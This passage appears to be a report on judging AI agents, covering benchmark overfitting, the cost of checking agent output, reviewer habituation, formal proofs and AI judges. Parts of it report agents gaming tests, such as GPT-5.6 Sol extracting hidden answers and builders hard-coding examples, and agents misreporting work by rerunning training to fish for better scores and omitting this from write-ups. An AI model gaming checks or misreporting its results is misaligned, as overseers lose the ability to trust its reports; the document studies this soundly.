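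The two mistakes needed separate corrections. Random test values would have exposed this shortcut, but the requirements would still have been incomplete, and a later version might have lost its data in a crash. Even with complete requirements, a test with predictable values could not have distinguished a program that stored them from one that calculated them. A mathematical proof would not have been enough either, because it can only establish that a program meets the written requirements under the assumed conditions.

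The shop's test of its refund agent could have the same weaknesses. The shop's policy might omit the rule that a customer can get only one refund per item, and the test might not include a customer who asks twice. Both omissions would make the agent's score too high.

An agent can score much higher on examples used during its development than on new cases. In *AgentSWE*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to create ten kinds of agent, including one that translates scientific papers and one that repairs software. Each coding agent received written requirements and two example cases, on which it could test its work repeatedly. The researchers then ran the finished agent on six new cases. Five models made 50 attempts in total. In 11 of them, the coding agent reached at least 90 points out of 100 on the examples, but the agents delivered in those attempts averaged 9.9 on the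 new cases.

Some builders had tailored their work to the examples, and one had written both examples into its program, but this explains only part of the fall. The new cases were also designed to cover requirements that the examples left out, and many of the finished agents crashed or ran out of time.

Another part of the study isolates the tailoring better. Builders had to improve a working agent, and the visible and new cases came from the same pool. The average gain was 13.1 points on the visible cases and 1.8 on the new ones. On the PinchBench benchmark, DeepSeek-V4-Pro added rules that matched keywords to the visible types of task. Its agent gained 59.4 points on the visible cases and lost 15.1 on the new ones. A vendor that keeps adjusting its harness to raise a public benchmark score runs the same risk, even without intending to cheat.

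### Clean conditions

Many benchmark tasks come with a clear request, the right files and working tools, while ordinary requests are often vague or incomplete. Lorica (2026), in *One question I'd ask every team building agents*, compares testing agents on carefully written requests to testing a medical device with trained nurses when patients will be the ones using it.

Missing information can cause many of an agent's failures. In *Benchmarking LLM Agents for Behaviorally Adequate Test Generation from Software Requirements* (2026), coding agents wrote software tests from a description of what a program should do. Some of their tests ran correctly but missed faults they should have caught. Information missing from the description accounted for 90% to 99% of these inadequate tests, depending on the agent.

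The missing information was in the agent's own workspace in 120 of the 200 tests that the researchers examined for this problem. On one project, tests that opened a relevant sample file caught all the faults 81.8% of the time, compared with 24.6% for tests that constructed their own data. An employee who knew the project might have known to look for that file. A benchmark that puts everything into the request doesn't test whether an agent can find missing information, so its scores will overstate performance in workplaces where people leave things out.

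Rabanser and colleagues point out that most benchmarks stay fixed while companies move databases and change data formats, and they recommend retesting agents as conditions change. The evidence that such changes lower agents' success is weaker, though, since most agents handled changed formats well in the group's own robustness tests.

Some benchmarks are at least as messy as ordinary work. OpenAI notes that the SWE-bench tasks grew out of long exchanges between a program's maintainers and contributors. But the agent may receive only a short description, with nobody to answer its questions.

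### Do benchmarks understate what agents can do?

That last point supports the opposite complaint, that benchmarks underrate agents. Tests that are too strict reject correct work, and a poor harness can make a model score below its ability. Many benchmarks also give an agent one attempt and no human help, whereas a buyer's staff could explain an unclear request, point out a mistake or ask for another try.

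Wang and colleagues tested several kinds of help in AgentSWE, with mixed results. Going from no examples to two raised the average score on two of the jobs by 34.3 and 29.3 points. Adding two more made almost no difference on one of these jobs and lowered the score on the other from 33.5 to 15.2.

Better prompting was no more dependable. Prescribing a design for the finished agent left one job's score about the same and cut the other's from 29.6 to 7.4. An instruction to write extra test cases raised one score from 39.2 to 48.9, but repeated attempts varied so much that the increase could be due to chance. Each score is an average of only three attempts.

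More time did not close the gap between familiar and new cases either. The researchers repeated all ten jobs, allowing two and a half times as long for each case and adding one requirement. The finished agents averaged 70.3 on the familiar examples and 31.5 on the new cases. Models also often failed to use feedback. In eight of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's ten attempts to add features to existing programs, the final version still violated a requirement that the feedback had flagged.

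Retries look more promising. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 32.8, 33.3 and 90.5 in three attempts to add the same feature to a tutoring program. GPT-5.4 also gained from repeated runs of Microsoft's office tasks.

The complaint is therefore partly right. Agents can do more than many headline scores suggest when the tests are fair, the harness is suitable and someone chooses among several attempts. But someone has to examine those attempts, so this is little evidence that an agent can work unattended.

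## What does it cost to check an agent's work?

An agent saves labour only if checking its work, redoing its failures and absorbing the errors that slip through cost less than doing the job by hand. Running the agent is often the smallest cost. Researchers have measured some of these costs fairly well for computer code, but there is much less evidence for other work and almost none on what missed errors cost.

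### The cost of one delegated job

Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model a worker who can either do a task by hand or give it to an AI system and check the result. If the check turns up an error, the worker redoes the task. The expected cost of delegating is therefore the agent's cost, plus checking, plus redoing the errors that the worker catches. The model treats the harm from missed errors separately, but a buyer can add it as a fourth term:

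cost = A + V + (1 − p) × c × H + (1 − p) × (1 − c) × L

Here A is the cost of running the agent, V the cost of checking, p the agent's success rate, c the share of its errors that the check catches, H the cost of doing the job by hand, and L the loss from a missed error.

Suppose the shop's bookkeeper takes 60 minutes to reconcile a supplier's statement with the shop's orders. Running the agent costs as much as 2 minutes of labour, and the bookkeeper takes 15 minutes to check its answer. The agent is right 70% of the time, and the bookkeeper catches 90% of its errors. Out of 100 statements, the agent gets 30 wrong. The bookkeeper catches and redoes 27 of those and misses the other 3.

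The first three terms add up to 33.2 minutes per statement (2 + 15 + 16.2). If a missed error takes 600 minutes to fix, the fourth term adds 18 minutes, for a total of 51.2, and delegating saves almost nine minutes. If a missed error takes 1,200 minutes to fix, the total is 69.2 minutes, and the bookkeeper would finish sooner by doing the job by hand.

| Cost of a missed error | By hand | Agent, unchecked | Agent, checked |
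|---|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | 60 | 20 | 35 |
| 600 minutes | 60 | 182 | 51.2 |
| 1,200 minutes | 60 | 362 | 69.2 |

With these numbers, checked delegation is the best choice only when a missed error loses the worker between about 116 and 893 minutes. Below that range, checking takes more time than it saves, and above it, the agent isn't worth using. The same three choices appear in Huang and colleagues' model, where workers switch between them abruptly, so someone slightly better or worse at checking may make a completely different choice.

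Improving the checker can save about as much time as improving the agent. When a missed error adds 1,200 minutes, raising the agent's success rate from 70% to 80% cuts the total time from 69.2 to 51.8 minutes. Keeping the success rate at 70% but catching 95% of errors instead of 90% cuts it to 52.1 minutes.

The bookkeeper could also spend longer on each check. Huang and colleagues assume diminishing returns, and one of their formulas for the share of errors caught is 1 − e^(−αs), where s is the effort spent and α is the checker's skill. If 15 minutes catches 90% of errors, then 30 minutes catches 99%. The longer check would reduce the total from 69.2 minutes to 53.4, so delegating would save time after all. If a missed error wasted only 600 minutes, the longer check would instead raise the total slightly, from 51.2 minutes to 51.6. Real checks may also get harder as they go on, because the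 checker finds the obvious mistakes first and may then have to recalculate the answer or ask an expert.

The example assumes the bookkeeper never makes a mistake, which favors working by hand. Suppose instead that 2% of statements done by hand contain an error, including those the bookkeeper redoes. Counting 1,200 minutes for each error, working by hand then averages 84 minutes per statement and checked delegation 75.7, so delegation becomes the better choice. The formula also leaves out false alarms, which count against delegation. If the bookkeeper wrongly rejected 10% of the agent's correct answers, redoing them would add an average of 4.2 minutes per statement.

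The person who decides how carefully to check may also bear only part of the loss. If a missed error takes 60 minutes from the bookkeeper and 1,200 from the shop, the bookkeeper loses the least time by skipping the check, even though that choice loses the shop the most.

### How much of the output needs checking?

Checking costs less if a person can safely skip some of the output. *The Checking Problem* (Ahuja, 2026) measured how much can be skipped in six kinds of financial services document work: extracting fixed fields from fund documents, screening names against a list, reconciling account balances, classifying clients under a regulation, summarising a filing with sources, and comparing several filings.

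Ahuja ran four models on each task in three setups. In the plain setup, the model only had to give the answer. In the second, it also had to give a citation and its confidence for each item, and was told to decline if the document did not support an answer. The third added a second pass in which the model checked its own output against the source. Ahuja ran each of the 72 combinations of task, model and setup three times, which produced 5,093 scored items.

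Of the 72 combinations, 57 met a demonstration standard, meaning they got everything right on one document in one run. Only 32 met a production standard, which required at least 99% accuracy over all runs, the same answer each time, and citations that matched the source at least 95% of the time. Stated confidence also had to reach a discrimination score of 0.70, where 0.5 is chance.

Of the 25 that passed the demonstration and failed in production, 22 had an accuracy problem, usually along with another fault. The other three were accurate enough but gave different answers to the same question. Accuracy also depended heavily on the task. Every model extracted every field correctly in every setup, but average accuracy on reconciling balances was 80%. One model scored 93% over all six tasks but 32% on reconciliation. It did especially badly at giving the size of a discrepancy. When asked only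 whether a balance reconciled, it was right about half the time, so a demonstration with one such question would have had about an even chance of missing the problem.

Ahuja calculated the review burden by assuming that a reviewer checks the lowest-confidence answers first and stops once no more than 1% of all items are still wrong.

| Setup | Accuracy | Review burden | Burden with hindsight | Stayed within the 1% limit | Average time |
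|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 96.2% | 100% | 37.5% | 20 of 20 | 9.7 seconds |
| Citations and confidence | 94.8% | 49% | 40.0% | 17 of 20 | 11.9 seconds |
| Self-checking added | 94.8% | 44% | 47.0% | 16 of 20 | 22.1 seconds |

The method of calculation matters because the "hindsight" column assumes that the reviewer already knows where the errors are. Suppose a reviewer checks 100 answers, starting with the least confident, and may leave at most one error behind. If the errors are at positions 3, 10, 25 and 40, a reviewer who knows this can stop after 25 answers. But if the errors in the next batch are at positions 5, 20, 45 and 60, stopping at 25 would leave two, and the reviewer would have needed to go on to 45. A real reviewer has to choose the stopping point on old work and apply it to new work. Ahuja imitated this by setting the cut-off on half of the documents and testing it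 on the other half.

Measuring the burden of checking in hindsight understates it most when a tool gives no confidence scores. Every plain setup extracted all the fields correctly, so in hindsight nobody needed to check that work. But a reviewer could not have known this beforehand and had no scores to go by, so Ahuja's method requires checking everything. The paper's headline figure, a 2.7-fold understatement, is the ratio of 100% to 37.5% and applies only to the plain setup. With citations and confidence scores, the ratio is 1.2.

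The 100% figure is somewhat harsh on the plain setup. A firm that already knew its error rate was 3.8%, the average for that setup, could reach the 1% limit by checking about 74% of items at random. Asking for citations and confidence would still save the firm about a third of its checks, rather than half.

Self-checking took 2.3 times as long as the plain setup and did not make the answers more accurate. Its lower review burden is also doubtful, because the cut-off selected only 44% of the items for inspection when, in hindsight, reviewers would have needed to inspect 47%. That shortfall is consistent with self-checking breaking the error limit in four cases out of 20. The setup with citations and confidence broke it in three, and a difference of one case is too small to separate the two, although Ahuja describes self-checking as the only setup that failed to hold the limit.

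Ahuja worked alone and acknowledges the study's limits. The production standard reflects one practitioner's view of what a regulated firm needs. A program wrote the documents for four of the six tasks, and these are cleaner than real paperwork. No combination met the full production standard on the two tasks that used real filings. One answer key was wrong, so two models lost marks for correct answers until Ahuja noticed an odd result. The models only read documents and reported on them, whereas an agent that changes records can do damage before anyone reviews its output.

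The time each check takes also matters. Suppose two jobs each take an hour by hand, and an agent does each correctly 95% of the time. Checking an extracted field against the page takes 5 minutes, while checking a judgement about a client takes 50. If the reviewer catches 90% of the errors, the first job takes an average of 9.7 minutes and the second 54.7, before counting missed errors. Ahuja concludes more generally that a tool can be worth using even if someone reviews everything, when checking takes much less effort than doing the work.

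### Do reviewers keep catching errors?

Both calculations assume that reviewers keep catching the same share of errors. Ahuja calculated the burden without timing or testing real reviewers, and in effect assumed that they catch every error they look at. In the bookkeeper's example, where a missed error loses 600 minutes, delegation stops saving time if reviewers catch less than about 85% of errors.

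Records of code review give some reason to expect such a fall. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) follows 400 repeat reviewers through 11,429 reviews of code changes written by agents. As reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points, and they wrote 22% fewer comments on individual lines. The changes did not get smaller, and the shift followed each reviewer's experience rather than the date, so better models are unlikely to be the main cause. In the same projects, approval of code written by people fell.

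Reviews took three and a half times as long to complete, but the researchers think changes mostly sat in a queue while people spent less time inspecting them. They call this habituation. Experienced reviewers may instead have learned which of an agent's changes are safe to approve quickly, which would be a sensible way to save time. Distinguishing between these explanations would require counting the errors that reviewers missed, which can't be done from approvals and comments.

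Outside programming, most of the evidence comes from self-reports. In a survey by Epoch AI, workers reported using 66% of AI outputs with minor revisions or none, and revising 27% more extensively. They used only 6% unchanged, so they seem to read most of what they get. But the amount of editing was not consistently related to how much time they thought they had saved. A worker may spend a long time checking an output that needs no edits, or accept a wrong one after a glance.

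### Is checking becoming the bottleneck?

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that these costs will come to dominate, because producing output is getting cheaper faster than verifying it. In their model, the cost of automating a task is its complexity divided by the product of computing power and available knowledge. Both of those are growing, so the cost keeps falling. The cost of verifying a task is different:

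cost to verify = wage × feedback delay ÷ experience

The feedback delay is the time it takes for a mistake to become apparent. A programmer learns of some errors in milliseconds, while an investor may wait years. An expert can often tell that something is wrong without waiting, but experts are expensive. If a reviewer with twice the experience needs half the time and charges three times the hourly rate, the check costs 50% more.

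An agent takes over a task when automating it costs less than a person's wage, and a firm can afford to verify the result when verification costs less than a set budget. Catalini and colleagues define the measurability gap as the share of tasks that agents can do for less than a person's wage minus the share that firms can afford to verify. If those shares were 60% and 40%, the gap would be 20 percentage points. Catalini and colleagues expect the gap to widen. They also expect competition to push firms into using agents for tasks they can't afford to verify, because each firm keeps the savings while other people share the damage.

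In the bookkeeper's example, an agent that cost nothing to run would save only 2 of the 51.2 minutes. One with a 95% success rate would cut the total to 22.7 minutes, 15 of them spent on checking. Once there was enough evidence that the agent was that accurate, the bookkeeper could check only a sample and save most of the remaining time. Progress in AI can therefore reduce the need for checking as well as the cost of production.

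Part of the argument is also true by definition. Once a machine can do a check, such as running a test on a program, Catalini and colleagues count it as production rather than verification. Only checks that still need a person count as verification, so automation can hardly make verification cheaper. A buyer cares about the total cost and would count an automated test that replaced an hour of reading as a cheaper check. The feedback delay also exists without agents. A ten-year investment takes ten years to show its results whoever chose it, and firms have long relied on people whose work they could not quickly verify. Agents add to the volume of work, so a manager who can judge one agent's work may not have time to judge that of a hundred.

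Software is the best place to test the prediction because code passes through recorded stages. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from a year earlier. Developers who had adopted all three generations of tools, up to agents that work on their own, saved 180% more code changes and worked on 50% more projects, but made only 30% more software releases.

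The researchers attribute the shrinking gains to the stages that people still carry out, such as reviewing changes and managing releases. They estimate the elasticity of substitution between the AI's output and human effort at 0.25, so more of one is a poor replacement for the other. For a single stage in which the two count equally and human effort stays fixed, the standard formula gives a 24% increase in output from 180% more code, and only 26% from an unlimited amount.

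Review is only one of those human stages, though, and not every change is worth releasing. Demirer and colleagues also found more new apps in the main app stores since mid-2025 but no increase in their total use, so low demand may be part of the problem. They could measure quality only indirectly, and their data leave out software that companies write for internal use.

*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) provides a better test because its data include the review stage. The researchers used work records from 718 firms from January 2021 to March 2026 and compared firms that adopted AI tools early with those that adopted them late or never. After a firm adopted coding agents, its engineers wrote 30% more lines of code and submitted 23% more changes for review. The number of finished jobs that reached users did not rise significantly, and the data rule out an increase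 of more than 12%. The researchers found no sign that the jobs had become bigger. Reviews took longer, more of the submitted changes needed revision, and reviewers made more comments.

A company can also get past the bottleneck by checking less. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) describes a company that told its developers to double their output with AI. Ten months later they had done so, and each reviewer had about twice as many changes to handle. Automated review soon covered more of the code than people did, and a growing share of human reviews were approvals without comment. Yet the share of changes that the company later had to undo or repair did not rise.

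That result counts against the more pessimistic half of Catalini and colleagues' argument. If unchecked work were causing hidden damage that builds up, some of it should have started to appear as repairs. But the result comes from one company, and a count of repairs includes only the faults that somebody has noticed, while the theory is about faults that take years to come to light.

*The End of Code Review* (2026) takes the opposite view to Catalini and colleagues and argues that human review of code no longer justifies its cost. Developers at large organisations spend 10% to 15% of their working hours on it, and as automated reviewers improve, fewer faults need a person to catch them. In terms of the formula, the claim is that a human check now adds too little to c to be worth V. That may be right for well-tested code, where a missed error is easy to reverse. But for a payment system, where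 L is large, even a small increase in the share of errors caught could justify many hours of review.

These studies support Catalini and colleagues' description of the present better than their forecast. Review and other human stages are limiting the gains from faster coding. But none of them shows that the cost of verification can't fall, and software may not be typical of other work because it has better automatic checks than most.

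### METR's trials of experienced developers

If checking takes enough time, an AI tool can slow people down without their noticing. METR, the evaluation group behind the study of code maintainers, found this in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). It recruited 16 developers, who listed 246 real tasks from projects they had worked on for an average of five years. METR used a simulated coin toss to decide whether the developer could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, most used the code editor Cursor with the models Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 3.7 Sonnet.

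The tasks took developers 19% longer with AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had done so by 20%. Among outside experts, economists had forecast a 39% reduction in time and machine-learning researchers 38%.

In screen recordings, the developers accepted less than 44% of what the AI produced and spent 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output. On a task that would take 100 minutes by hand and 119 with AI, that is about 11 minutes. The developers also spent time writing instructions and waiting for answers, and saved some on writing code and looking things up, so checking alone can't account for the slowdown. Becker and colleagues think the setting also contributed. The developers knew their projects very well, the projects averaged more than a million lines of code, and the AI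 lacked much of the unwritten knowledge the work required. They warned against assuming the same result for newer models or unfamiliar code.

The trial is now mainly of historical interest, and METR's attempt to repeat it shows how hard the question has become to answer. The new trial began in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that AI cut task time by an estimated 18% for the ten developers who returned from the first trial and by 4% for the 47 new ones, but both confidence intervals include zero.

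METR considers even these estimates unreliable, and probably too low, because developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks because they did not want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided any task that would take two hours with AI and twenty without. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably made this worse. Developers who ran several agents at once also found it hard to say how long each task had taken, since they worked on something else while they waited.

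METR's other methods produce larger estimates of the gain but have their own weaknesses. METR (2026) used coding records from seven of its technical staff to estimate that tasks they did with Claude Code in January would have taken 1.5 to 13 times as long without it. METR treats this as a rough upper limit on the true gain, because people use AI for tasks they would otherwise not have bothered with.

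In a survey of 349 technical workers between February and April, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Median estimates of how much more valuable their work had become were lower, from 1.4 to 2 times. METR (2026) gives the example of a researcher who quickly builds an interactive data display that would have taken far longer by hand but matters little to the project. METR's own staff reported smaller gains than any other group surveyed, perhaps because they were thinking of the first trial, in which people overestimated the time savings by about 40 percentage points.

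The newest experiment compares two AI models, so nobody has to work without AI. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot published on 30 November, participants each had eight hours of active working time to make the same model-training script run faster. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to match the Opus 4.6 group's eight-hour result, which makes them 1.8 times as fast.

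The result shows that using a newer model instead of an older one can save people a good deal of time, even counting the time they spend supervising it. It does not show how either model compares with working by hand. A script's speed is also unusually easy to check, because timing it gives much of the answer. People may save much less time when they have to read a contract or a research report to check an agent's work.

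## Can software do the checking?

Software can do much of the checking when someone has stated exactly what a correct result is. It is less dependable when it has to judge whether work is good enough, and least dependable when an agent judges its own work. Most buyers will need several kinds of check, plus a person who checks a sample of the results to find what the software misses.

### Six kinds of check

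*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) calls success verifiable if evidence other than the model's own account can confirm it. Formal proof meets that standard best.

| Check | What a pass establishes | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | The stated result holds in every case | A statement that doesn't mean what people intended |
| Comparison with a required state | The stored records are right for this task | Anything outside those records, or a wrong requirement |
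| Tests | The work behaves correctly in the cases tried | All other cases |
| Fixed rules | None of the listed faults is present | Any fault not on the list |
| A second model's judgement | Another model found the work acceptable | Faults that models tend to overlook |
| The agent's own report | The agent reported success | Anything the agent got wrong or left out |

A formal proof could establish that the shop's payment program never refunds more than the customer paid, for any possible order. Comparing records could confirm that Mei Davis's return is in the database with the right item and amount. Tests would run the agent on sample orders, and a fixed rule could block refunds to a card that didn't pay for the order. A second model could read the conversation and judge whether the agent explained the policy properly.

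The checks are ranked by how much a pass proves, but a weaker check can still catch something that a stronger one misses. For example, Microsoft's comparison of database records does not cover most of what the agent tells the customer, which a second model could read.

### Proofs that a computer checks line by line

The case for automatic checking is strongest in mathematics. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one that has been exhaustively checked against the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic. Lean is a language for writing such proofs. A small program called the kernel checks every step and rejects the proof if any step doesn't follow.

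On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, which would take more than six months to read at one line per second without sleep. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records that Lean's kernel accepted all 175,187 parts of the proof on the day it was released, and that a separately written checker accepted the whole proof in under 28 minutes.

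The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. Programs could check that the code compiled, that it proved the intended formal statement and that every step was valid, but people had to confirm that the statement was the Riemann hypothesis. Experts in Lean and number theory had already vetted the statement in Mathlib, Lean's shared library. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) described it well before the proof existed, so nobody could have worded it to suit the proof.

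A small slip in a formal statement can change its meaning. Fermat's Last Theorem is that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b and c are positive whole numbers and n is 3 or more. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a Lean version that looks right but also allows zero. This makes the statement false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³, but Lean still accepts it as properly written.

That slip is fairly harmless, because nobody could prove the false statement. A slip that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. If someone mistakenly wrote the theorem for values of n that are both at least 3 and less than 3, Lean would accept a trivial proof, because no such values exist.

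Checking the statement can also be a large job. The AI company Axiom announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem in algebra known for its very long proof. According to Xena, the statement depends on about 5,600 lines of essential definitions in an AI-written library, and in November no one was known to have carefully checked some of the most intricate ones. Xena describes the proof itself as the best evidence that the definitions are right, presumably because a wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false.

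Readers also need to know which theorem the code proves. OpenAI released 722 AI-written mathematics papers in October 2026, and Lean code accompanies 290 of the results. In about 38 of those, roughly one in eight, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its code covers only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed that the code proves every main theorem, but a reader could easily assume it does when a result "comes with Lean code".

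The checker can have bugs too. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a short spike in 2026 in the number of bugs found in Lean's kernel and other checkers, after AI models became very good at finding them. Some people worried that an agent might exploit such a bug instead of proving its theorem, though Breitner has not seen an agent try this unless asked to. The usual defence is to run a proof through several checkers written by different programmers, because a bug in one is unlikely to be in the others. Two of the checkers that accepted the Riemann proof, including one by Breitner, also come with a formal proof that they can't accept a false proof.

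Few buyers can use this method for ordinary work. A shop would first have to turn its refund policy into exact conditions, and a mistake in those conditions would have the same effect as the zero in Fermat's Last Theorem.

### Comparing a live system with a required state

A benchmark's grader can compare records because the benchmark's makers worked out the right answer in advance. Live work has no such answer, but people can often list conditions that a correct result must meet. Zhang, Huang and Qiu (2026), in *Can AI Agents Deliver Verifiable Network-Wide Outcomes Across Authority Boundaries?*, tried this with agents that configure computer networks. Each agent controlled one router, a device that directs network traffic, so no agent could see whether the whole network worked.

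For each task, the researchers listed the observations that would show success. In one task, two routers each had to report the other as a neighbour. After the agents finished, software collected these observations and compared them with the required values. The full system also required an AI verifier to approve. In 45 runs, 32 of which succeeded, its verdict always matched that of a separate evaluator. A second method used only the agents' commands and their immediate results. It confirmed none of the 32 successes, because a router accepting a command doesn't show that the other routers responded.

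Zhang and colleagues also tested 27 sets of evidence that came from the wrong router, contained a substituted record or were out of date. A check of the content alone accepted all 27, including nine from networks that had since broken. Software that also checked the source and age rejected all of them. The shop's checker would likewise need to check Davis's own order, and to do so after the refund.

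Such a check covers only the conditions on the list. The experiment was also small. It used six kinds of task, and the 45 runs included only three of them.

Tests prove less than this because they try only some of the possible cases, and a capable agent can cheat on them. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, the model sometimes submitted code designed to reveal information about the hidden tests, and in another task it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with the same harness, and its estimate of the model's ability depended heavily on how it treated those attempts. Tests are therefore stronger evidence when the agent cannot access them or the answers.

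### Fixed rules and AI verifiers

A second model seems a natural way to catch faults that nobody thought to write a rule for. Zhang and colleagues tested this with six defect-free files of network evidence and 24 altered copies. Each copy had one visible defect: an outdated snapshot, output from a command that wasn't on the list, an observation that a later one contradicted, or a summary presented as raw output from a device.

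Two AI verifiers, which used GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.3 Codex Spark, judged each file three times without knowing which ones had defects. Both accepted all six sound files and all 24 altered ones every time. A simple rule-based checker accepted the six sound files and rejected the 24 altered ones.

The experiment shows that a rule is a good way to catch a fault that someone can describe exactly. It doesn't show that rules are better than models in general, because the 24 altered files came from only six originals, both verifiers used small models, and the researchers had written the rules for exactly these four defects. The system's existing rules, which they had not written for these defects, also let all 24 files through.

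The result is still discouraging for AI verifiers. People add them to catch what the existing rules miss, and here they caught nothing. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their verifier's benefit is unproven. A fairer test would use stronger models and less familiar evidence.

### When an AI reviewer is useful

Breitner's account of the Lean bugs is much more favourable to AI review. People had found very few serious bugs in Lean's kernel over many years, and AI models then helped to find several within months. The results may differ from those of the network experiment partly because the models had to give a different kind of answer. A programmer can try to reproduce a bug that a model reports, but has no comparable way to test a model's approval of a file. An AI reviewer's objections are therefore easier to rely on than its approvals, and a buyer can benefit from the objections without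 letting the reviewer approve anything.

Other evidence also suggests that AI judges approve work too readily. The AI judge for the freelance projects passed far more of the newer models' work than people did. In Epoch AI's tests on its own work, Hong found that models preferred their own output to better work by people. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, complains that GPT-6.2 Astra seems very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. This is one commentator's impression, but a buyer who relied on an AI judge would struggle to notice the problem.

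Vendors may defend an AI judge by reporting how often it agrees with people. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) shows that this number can mean little. Suppose a person and an AI judge review the same 100 pieces of work.

| | Person passes | Person fails |
|---|---|---|
| AI judge passes | 85 | 5 |
| AI judge fails | 5 | 5 |

The person and the AI judge agree on 90 of the 100 pieces of work. But the person failed ten, and the AI judge failed only five of those. A judge that passed everything would also have agreed with the person on 90.

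Cohen's kappa is a measure of agreement that allows for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

Both reviewers pass 90% of the work, so they would agree 82% of the time by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Kappa divides their agreement above chance, 0.08, by the most possible, 0.18, which gives about 0.44. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The judge that passed everything would score 0.

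A buyer should ask what share of bad work a judge catches, but measuring this requires enough examples of bad work. In another of Jarmak's examples, 950 of 1,000 items are routine, 30 are borderline and 20 have defects. A random sample of 100 would typically contain two defective items, so missing one would change the measured detection rate by 50 percentage points. Testing the judge on 40 items of each kind gives a better estimate of the detection rate.

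However, the balanced test makes false alarms look rarer than they will be in use. Suppose the judge flags 30 of the 40 defective items and two of the 40 routine ones. Leaving borderline items aside, 30 of its 32 flags are right. At the same rates, it would flag 15 of the 20 defective items in the full 1,000 and about 48 of the 950 routine ones, so only about a quarter of its flags would be right.

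### What an agent's own report is worth

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes reports that were misleading without being directly untrue. Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of processor time each to invent a method for training AI models. Neither came close to matching a recent human method that they had not seen. Both repeated nearly identical training runs, which gave random variation more chances to produce a good score. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the trained model).

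Reporting the best of several runs can make a useless method look good. If scores vary from run to run with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above the average. Fable 5's write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Both write-ups described the methods in detail but omitted that the methods did little or drew on existing work. Epoch's researchers had to check every result themselves.

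The fact that an agent submitted its work may be no evidence that it solved the task. Jarmak describes an experiment with 1,750 runs of four models, in which one model submitted work every time but solved only 44% of its tasks.

An agent's report is more useful if the agent admits when it doesn't know something. The testing firm Artificial Analysis asks models factual questions on many subjects and measures how often they guess when they don't know the answer. Its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol. Its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives October rates of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. The Google models ran at high effort and the others at maximum effort.

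These rates measure wrong answers as a share of the questions a model didn't answer correctly, not as a share of all its answers. GPT-6.2 Astra still had the second-highest accuracy on the same test. Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 of 100 questions. One guesses wrong on 59% of the other 40, so it gives about 24 wrong answers among 84. The other guesses wrong on 4%, so it gives one or two wrong answers among about 62. About 28% of the first model's answers are wrong, compared with less than 3% of the second's.

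These rates come from answering factual questions, which is different from changing a customer's order, so they don't predict how often an agent will falsely report that it issued a refund. But they do show that leading models differ greatly in how readily they decline to answer instead of guessing. Asking an agent to check its own work is not a reliable fix, since self-checking did not improve accuracy in Ahuja's financial tasks.

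### Why a second checker may add little

Two checkers that each miss 20% of errors will together miss 4% (0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04) only if they make their mistakes independently.

Suppose the shop's agent makes 100 errors, and 15 involve purchases split between two cards, an error neither AI checker can recognise. Each checker also misses five of the other 85, so each misses 20 in total. If their misses among the 85 are independent, both checkers will miss an average of about 0.3 of those errors (85 × 5/85 × 5/85). About 15 errors therefore get past both checkers, nearly four times the four expected if all their misses were independent (100 × 20/100 × 20/100).

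A third checker with the same blind spot would still leave 15 errors. A cruder one that caught only half the errors of every kind, including split purchases, would leave about eight. A weak check of a different kind can therefore catch more of the remaining errors than another good check of the same kind.

In the network experiment, two different models accepted the same 24 defective files, which is consistent with a shared blind spot. Repeating each check three times did not help. Zhu and Cai list correlated failure among the drawbacks of using several agents. The Riemann proof was better protected because its checkers were separate programs written in different programming languages. A mistake in the formal statement would still have affected every checker, so people had to vet the statement separately.

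### Using spot checks to find what software misses

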